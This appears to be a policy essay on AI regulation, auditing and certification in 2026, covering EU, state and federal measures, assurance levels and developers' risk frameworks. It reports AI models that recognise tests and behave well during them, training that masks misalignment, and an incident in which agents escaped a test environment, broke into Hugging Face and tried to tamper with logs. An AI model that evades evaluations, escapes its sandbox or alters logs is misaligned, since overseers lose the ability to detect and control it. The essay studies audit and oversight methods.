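General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, need no approval before release. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Under the Act these measures can go as far as recalling a model, so if a regulator rejects a model, it does so after release.

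Most enforcement relies on a voluntary Code of Practice. Martino Lena describes the code as creating a presumption of compliance for companies that sign it, but under the Act only harmonised standards create that presumption. Providers can still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance.

She mainly argues that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions it barely controls. The code tells providers when to disclose something but largely lets them choose what is relevant and how to describe it. Her example is OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refuses to do something dangerous, testers can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counts refusals as successes at the task because it would rather overestimate the danger than miss it. She considers this defensible, but it is a judgement about which error is worse, and the report doesn't separate it from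 the technical decisions. OpenAI also reports that monitoring the model's reasoning had become less reliable. It released the model anyway and relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, and that providers explain what they decided at each one. Regulators could then compare companies and challenge outliers without deciding the right answer in advance.

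She somewhat overstates the Office's weakness. The code names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Office can also test a model using its own methods. But the provider proposes the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable, so it has a say in the part of a safety claim that is hardest to check. Her list would open that choice to criticism, but the provider would still make it.

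### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation in California and for a first violation in New York.

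California's legislature defined a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon. But the developer decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and which safeguards would suffice.

A company's own idea of "safe enough" acquires legal force, but only against that company. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon, while a competitor promises this only for models that could guide a novice through the entire process. Both then release a model that gives significant but incomplete help. Only the first company has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. Developers can change their promises, but in California they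 must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

This approach makes voluntary promises enforceable. It also relies on developers, who know their models better than legislators do, and avoids statutory thresholds that might be out of date within months. But a company that promises more has more promises it could break, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep frameworks vague. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed would have held every developer to one external standard by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated by the governor removed that prohibition.

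Other lawmakers are adopting similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists four measures that recur in American and foreign legislation, including a published, often redacted, safety framework. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices matter beyond the state.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law also regulates auditors' access, the retention of records and the publication of results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. But accountants apply rules that their clients did not write, while an AI auditor in Illinois will presumably spend much of the time checking whether a developer follows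 its own framework. A clean report on a weak framework could therefore look better than a critical report on a strict one.

Regulators can also require an audit without requiring anyone to pass it. New York City, for example, lets employers use automated hiring tools only after a bias audit. A bad report in Illinois could still hurt a developer, because customers, insurers and courts can read what the developer publishes.

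States are also starting to decide who may offer AI audits. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering audits, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. This could change if Congress overrides state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that covers both frontier model safety and federal pre-emption.

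### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and prevent models from breaking into other systems.
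- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the "Super Intelligence" safety accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Duball found no mechanism to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

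The companies have since agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

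The accord does not define the auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them, but under the accord a company could, for example, hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks.

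Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the developer's staff intended. A filter that blocks 60% of dangerous requests operates as intended if the company aimed for 60%. Yet the signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence that the technology itself operates as intended, which is a much larger claim. The accord also does not define "alignment", which the first layer is supposed to monitor.

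Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

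A separate federal procedure may matter more. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain models 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting these models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement is functionally equivalent to a licensing regime, in which the president decides what standards models must meet and when companies may release them. If so, buyers can infer from a model's release that it met the government's standards, but they can't find out what those standards were.

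### A standards body for the industry

If developers choose their own standards and auditors, an industry body could at least give them common ones. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the Google DeepMind co-founder who later called for certification, proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

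FINRA is a private organisation that inspects American stockbrokers, writes rules for them and punishes violations. It can do this because federal law obliges most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, whereas an AI developer that left a voluntary body could go on selling its models.

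Such a body could hire specialists, update its tests faster than a legislature, and hold competitors to the same threshold, so that no developer could gain an advantage by choosing an easier test. But the largest companies might write standards that suit their own methods and burden smaller competitors. They might also agree on a low threshold, and a common mark would make it look like expert consensus.

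Expert consensus may be some way off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds "little agreement around key risks" and how they might arise, and notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Miranda Bogen, who directs the centre's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot by themselves change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibility. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to let outside evaluators into their development process.

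### Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

Governments can also reward certification by protecting certified companies from lawsuits. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as such a plan. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) summarises the bill, under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Early drafts offered developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and damage. A later draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, called for a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", so a certification verdict would have had to specify which one a model met.

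The governor approved a much-changed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law directs a state agency to work with interested groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. Neither Transparency Coalition nor ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* mentions legal protection among the bill's provisions, so the state seems to be setting up the verifiers first and may or may not add legal protection later.

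Supporters of protection argue that developers will not volunteer for a demanding examination without something in return. They also point out that a developer currently learns whether it was careful enough only after an accident, when a jury decides, and that with a certificate it would know in advance. Specialist verifiers could also update their requirements faster than courts, which must wait for someone to sue.

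Opponents of a full defence worry about people injured by a certified system. If the certificate was wrong, the defence leaves the victim to bear the loss from the certifier's mistake. The defence also weakens the developer's reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. A developer that has to pay for accidents will buy the safeguard, but one with a full defence has no accident costs to save by buying it.

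Under a weaker law, courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. To use invented numbers, if victims still won half their cases, the safeguard would save the developer $2.5 million a year and remain worth buying. If they won a quarter, it would save $1.25 million, and the developer would not buy it. Legal protection would also attract developers to the most lenient verifier, which is a serious problem if they choose and pay the verifier themselves, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

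American law on medical devices suggests a compromise, in which a developer's legal protection depends on how thorough the review was. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a device blocks many injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused the same protection to a device that regulators had only found equivalent to an older one. The full review took an average of 1,200 hours and the lighter one about 20. On the same principle, an AI certificate based on document review would protect a developer much less than one based on months of testing, and perhaps not at all. Strong protection would be hard to justify today because no AI certifier has a long record of predicting accidents.

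### What a reasonable customer would understand

State framework laws hold a developer to its own words, but under American consumer-protection law it also matters how other people understood them. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

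The test suits certification labels because it covers ambiguous claims. If reasonable customers understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. A vendor that advertises a "safety-certified" homework chatbot to parents therefore can't rely on a technical definition in the certifier's handbook if parents reasonably conclude that somebody tested it with children. The same words in a sales document for a bank's security team might be acceptable, because a reasonable security specialist would ask about the scope.

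Under the FTC's *Green Guides* for environmental marketing, a seal that does not convey the basis for its certification probably suggests general environmental benefits, which the seller can rarely prove. The seller should therefore state prominently which benefits the certification covers. Even with a certificate from an independent body, the seller still needs evidence for everything the seal reasonably conveys. The guides do not cover AI, but the same reasoning applies. A seal that says only "AI safety" encourages the nurse's conclusion that the system will seldom hurt anyone, while one that says "met UL 3115, version 2.1, planning software only" does not.

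Certifiers can be liable too. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, whose privacy seal Edelman had studied, of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Because the complaint was about the missing rechecks, the FTC did not have to show that any certified website had mistreated its visitors.

An AI developer's safety claims are harder to disprove than a promise to carry out yearly checks. The FTC would have to establish what customers took a phrase such as "safe for general use" to mean, and then show that the model did not meet that standard. A developer could cite its published framework and test results in its defense, but these would help only if reasonable customers had understood the phrase the same way.

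## What does an auditor's conclusion actually claim?

A seller needs evidence for whatever its customers reasonably take a safety claim to mean, and for AI systems that evidence is increasingly an auditor's report. Auditors word their conclusions to claim no more than they checked. Accountants, for example, offer two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For "limited" assurance, they write that nothing came to their attention to suggest that a company's statements are wrong. "Reasonable" assurance takes much more work, and allows them to write that in their opinion the statements are right in all important respects.

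### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence people can place in an audit's conclusion, given how long the auditors worked, what they could see and what they did.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
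| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. They test several versions from outside, with safety filters on and off, and read some internal documents | They found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take more skill to elicit, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least. They see some of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents and past decisions, and interview staff | They reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
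| 3, high | Several years. They have full access to every model and may examine any system or decision | They can see all major training runs and releases, and found none that the company had hidden | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams make surprise inspections and check tamper-evident records from the hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to cheat | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

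Level 2 is the first level at which auditors rely mainly on their own findings. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers get. A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word for this, and so could miss a substitution like PIP's hidden gel. At level 3 the company no longer pays its own auditors.

When they published the scheme in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 audits were already possible and level 2 audits would be by the middle of the year. They suggested that level 3 could follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from about $300,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the paper's many authors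 work for AIUC, UL Solutions or METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so their employers have an interest in the demand for audits.

Even an accurate finding can mislead readers who apply it to more than the auditors examined. Auditors might study a company's flagship chatbot while its researchers use an internal model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when software splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. A company that guards its public service well might still protect its trained models poorly, so a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards the auditors praised. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

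### "This model is safe", as an auditor could sign it

Suppose that a developer asks its auditor to confirm that "Model M is safe". At level 1, an honest auditor could sign something like this:

> We tested version 3.1 of Model M from outside between 2 and 27 March 2026, with its safety filters on and off. Using the tests listed in the annex, we found no evidence that it can reliably help a user carry out a novel cyberattack. We relied on the company's account of how it trained the model, and we did not examine its other models. This finding lapses if the company changes the model, its filters or its tools.

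At level 4, the auditor might write:

> Throughout 2028 the company trained no undisclosed model above the agreed size, and it ran every copy of Model M with the agreed safeguards. Independent teams confirmed this from hardware records and surprise inspections. The finding holds even if the company tried to deceive us. It assumes that nobody knows how to break the cryptography that protects the records.

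Both statements are invented, but they follow the sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give. The first covers one hazard and one version of the model over less than a month. "No evidence" might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that four weeks was too short a time to find it. The second is far more certain, but it mostly concerns the company's conduct. Before anyone can call the model "safe" on that basis, somebody must also decide that the agreed safeguards are good enough, which again depends on how much risk to tolerate.

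The levels mainly measure how much auditors have to trust the company. A company can be completely honest and still not know how its model will behave. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques.

### Why "aligned" is harder to certify than a capability

An auditor needs only one successful run to show that a model can write working attack code, but no number of runs can show that a model will never deceive its users. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as an "evidence-of-absence problem" because researchers have to justify the claim that something unacceptable won't happen.

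If a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs. An assistant that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave almost 1,000 times daily. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a figure Navaie offers as an analogy, not a target. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion clean runs.

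The calculation also assumes that a model treats a test like any other request. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the leader of a team that studies the inner workings of models, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. The model scored 0%, apparently a perfect result, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

An auditor learns little from a pass if a misaligned model would pass too. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that any model without one will pass the test. If the test catches half of the models that have one, a pass reduces the chance to about 5%. If every such model recognises the test and behaves well during it, the chance stays at 10% however many times the model passes. Edelman judged the TRUSTe seal by the same reasoning.

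Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment that the non-profit lab Transluce published in August 2026. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented to the model. When that identity was an employee of an AI lab, the model's answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but auditors have lost one way of noticing them, because newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did.

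Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's work when it doesn't expect anyone to be looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Another approach is to make tests more realistic, and Anthropic revised its automated auditing tool to do this in January 2026. That month it also reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model that researchers had trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that sabotaged it covertly would be harder to catch.

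Developers can also improve a test score without improving much else. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of the company's misalignment tests. The model then misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate audits that the training had not imitated. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. The model's behaviour improved more broadly when they trained it on material that looked nothing like the tests, namely documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AIs that act admirably.

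Alignment training can carry over to new situations, but whether it does depends on what the developer trains the model on. A published alignment test therefore becomes less useful to a certifier as developers train on similar material. The certifier has to keep some tests secret, and those tests should differ from the developer's own in more than wording.

Independent checks are also rare in the research from which auditors take their methods. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and because the sample was small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

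### Comparing 21 sets of rules with what outsiders can check

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments expect evidence that dangerous properties are absent. By behavioural assurance they mean tests of what a model does, including attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour. They accept that such tests can measure bias, robustness to specified inputs and narrow capabilities, but argue that they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

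To find out how widespread the mismatch is, they compiled 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they recorded what it asks developers to document or test, what would have to be true of the model for this to be meaningful, what evidence it accepts, and how much access to the model that evidence assumes. Access runs from watching a model's outputs, through reading documents and seeing some of its internals, to full access and finally the privileged access of a state. They then compared the assumed access with what outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The result is a colour:

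- **Green:** Evaluators already have enough access.
- **Amber:** They have too little, but special arrangements could close the gap.
- **Red:** They would need access that no one currently provides at scale.

None of the 21 is entirely green. Sixteen are amber, including the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Three are red: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. Seth and Sankarapu consider Singapore the best example because it mostly limits its claims to what tests can measure.

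The table's colour coding is less reliable than it looks. The paper reports checking only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text and mentions no second coder. Its discussion counts four red entries, but the table contains three. One of the four checked entries is SB 53, which the paper describes as having no civil penalties, although the law allows fines. The paper also concludes that 17 of the 21 entries would still have a gap if five debatable amber entries were changed to green. Based on the table, the number would be 20 if those five still had a gap for hidden objectives, and 15 if they didn't.

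A more basic problem is that the colours do not follow from the rule. According to the table, SB 53 accepts test results and documents, which outside evaluators can obtain, so the entry should be green. Seth and Sankarapu colour it red because such evidence could never rule out a loss of control. Eight amber entries assume nothing beyond ordinary testing and should also be green. The colours therefore depend on the argument about hidden objectives, and anyone who rejects that argument has no reason to accept them.

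The argument is strong, but legislators may not have demanded the impossible. An auditor can check whether a developer has published the framework that SB 53 requires and is following it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that regulators may have chosen to regulate procedures because nobody can verify the outcome. They reply that the assurances in some legal texts still go beyond what those procedures can provide.

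One proposal is for laws to separate claims that tests can support from claims about a model's hidden properties. Claims of the second kind would be backed by additional evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. In one study cited in the proposal, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of other answers. The researchers in that study had access to the model's internal activity, which outside auditors usually lack.

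A probe can mislead too, because a developer could train a model to look honest on the probe. Seth and Sankarapu would also require an experiment that disables the parts of the network thought to be responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Auditors could do some of this now on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not on the largest models. They think governments should ask developers to prove less if a trial fails.

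### Can anyone certify a model that has no fixed use?

A hospital's dosing system has one job, so an auditor can list the drugs, the range of patients' ages and weights, and the mistakes a nurse might make when entering them, and then test a sample. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model, whose users may ask for a poem, a tax return or a chemical procedure. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for such a system, because the possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. The 3,000 runs without a failure in the earlier calculation would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kinds of request that the auditor thought to include.

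This objection defeats the claim "Model M is safe", but auditors can make smaller claims. Seth and Sankarapu suggest the form "the model reliably does X in context C", which auditors can test on examples the developer has not seen. If the claim also specifies a version and a date, it is about as testable as one about the dosing system. Similarly, Navaie points out that clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient, yet they make claims about treatments more reliable and easier to challenge.

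Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, and a doctor who prescribes it for something else knows that the approval doesn't cover that use. But a general-purpose model has no prescriber, and nearly everything people do with it is outside any list an auditor could write. Narrow claims about specific uses can help a bank that uses the model for one task, with fixed tools and a person checking the results, but they help less with deciding whether to release the model to everyone. Even many true claims of this kind don't show that the model is "safe", because some uses will be missing and people can combine harmless ones to do harm. Narrowing the claim also doesn't solve the problem of a model that recognises tests.

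### How auditors worked under New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City passed a law on automated hiring tools in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. The auditor's conclusion is therefore a set of numbers, which doesn't establish that the tool is fair or that it picks good employees.

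Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the scheme. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers had to settle both questions themselves. After industry lobbying, the city had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about what a legitimate auditor was. The researchers identified four roles among people who called themselves auditors.

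For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 a notice to applicants. But the researchers couldn't conclude that the others had broken the law, because an employer may decide for itself that the law doesn't cover its tool and need not tell anyone. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. This might mean that most tools treat men and women alike, or that employers with worse numbers decided the law did not apply to them. Anyone who judged hiring tools by the published audits would be relying on a sample the employers chose.

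The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes the law's scope as apparently too narrow to change what employers do.

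### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors of AI developers depend on employees as well as documents. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, so one with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo fears that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. He also objects that Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive material, although Amodei ruled out removing a finding just because it was unfavourable.

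OpenAI had already let outsiders in after a serious incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of its AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked for METR under contract. Their investigation was shorter than a level 1 audit, but working on OpenAI's premises gave them access that most level 1 auditors would not have. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

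OpenAI chose the audit's scope. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, notes that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. That week, roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and some tried to tamper with logs. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that cites reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than it had admitted.

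About a month after the investigators published their report, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

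OpenAI says the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

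The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and in their joint letter the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, they also deny leaking concerns to the press about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

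Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three describe different allegations. Only Korbak's account directly concerns contact with an auditor. The researchers fear OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may become more guarded with the next auditor. That would weaken any audit at level 2 or above, since auditors interview staff to learn whether a company does what its documents say. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements that specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with independent mediation of disputes. At the highest assurance levels, they also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. An agreement that also specified which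 employees may speak to the auditor and what they may share would have made Korbak's case easier to judge.

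## What do developers claim with these words, and what do their audiences hear?

Developers often describe a new model as safe or aligned, and no auditor has to approve the description. They decide for themselves how dangerous the model is, which safeguards it needs and how to describe it. Customers, investors and critics then interpret the words without having seen most of the evidence.

### How two companies grade their own models

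OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds for what its models can do, High and Critical. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explains that High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides.

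The same capability level can require different protections in different fields. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, High capability in biology or chemistry requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse, but High capability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

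In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. Some readers will have taken this to mean that Astra was Critical, which OpenAI did not claim.

Anthropic's best-known levels, its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), describe safeguards. In the company's first policy, from 2023, an ASL could refer to a model or to the protections around it, but since October 2024 it has referred only to the protections. Anthropic grades some dangers on a separate scale. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model had "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that it could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not "CB-2" capabilities, meaning that it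 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A customer who reads "ASL-3" and "CB-1" in the same document needs to know that only "CB-1" describes how dangerous the model is.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the main levels describe | A model's dangerous abilities | The safeguards now in place |
| Who decides | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy |
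| What the company undertakes | Adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, and during development of a Critical one | To keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against weapons misuse, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months |
| Outside involvement | Experts consulted during the work | A yearly outside check of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, and outside review of some risk reports |

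The yearly check in the last row covers procedure, not the quality of Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, are required to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

Both companies kept their own schemes when new laws arrived. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it complies with Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

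### The promise that readers heard

Anthropic's policy changed more than OpenAI's in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0 in February 2026. Four smaller revisions followed, the last in July, and Anthropic still listed the July revision as current in early December.

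Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could replace the experts needed to create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Its own plan is to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

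Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened.

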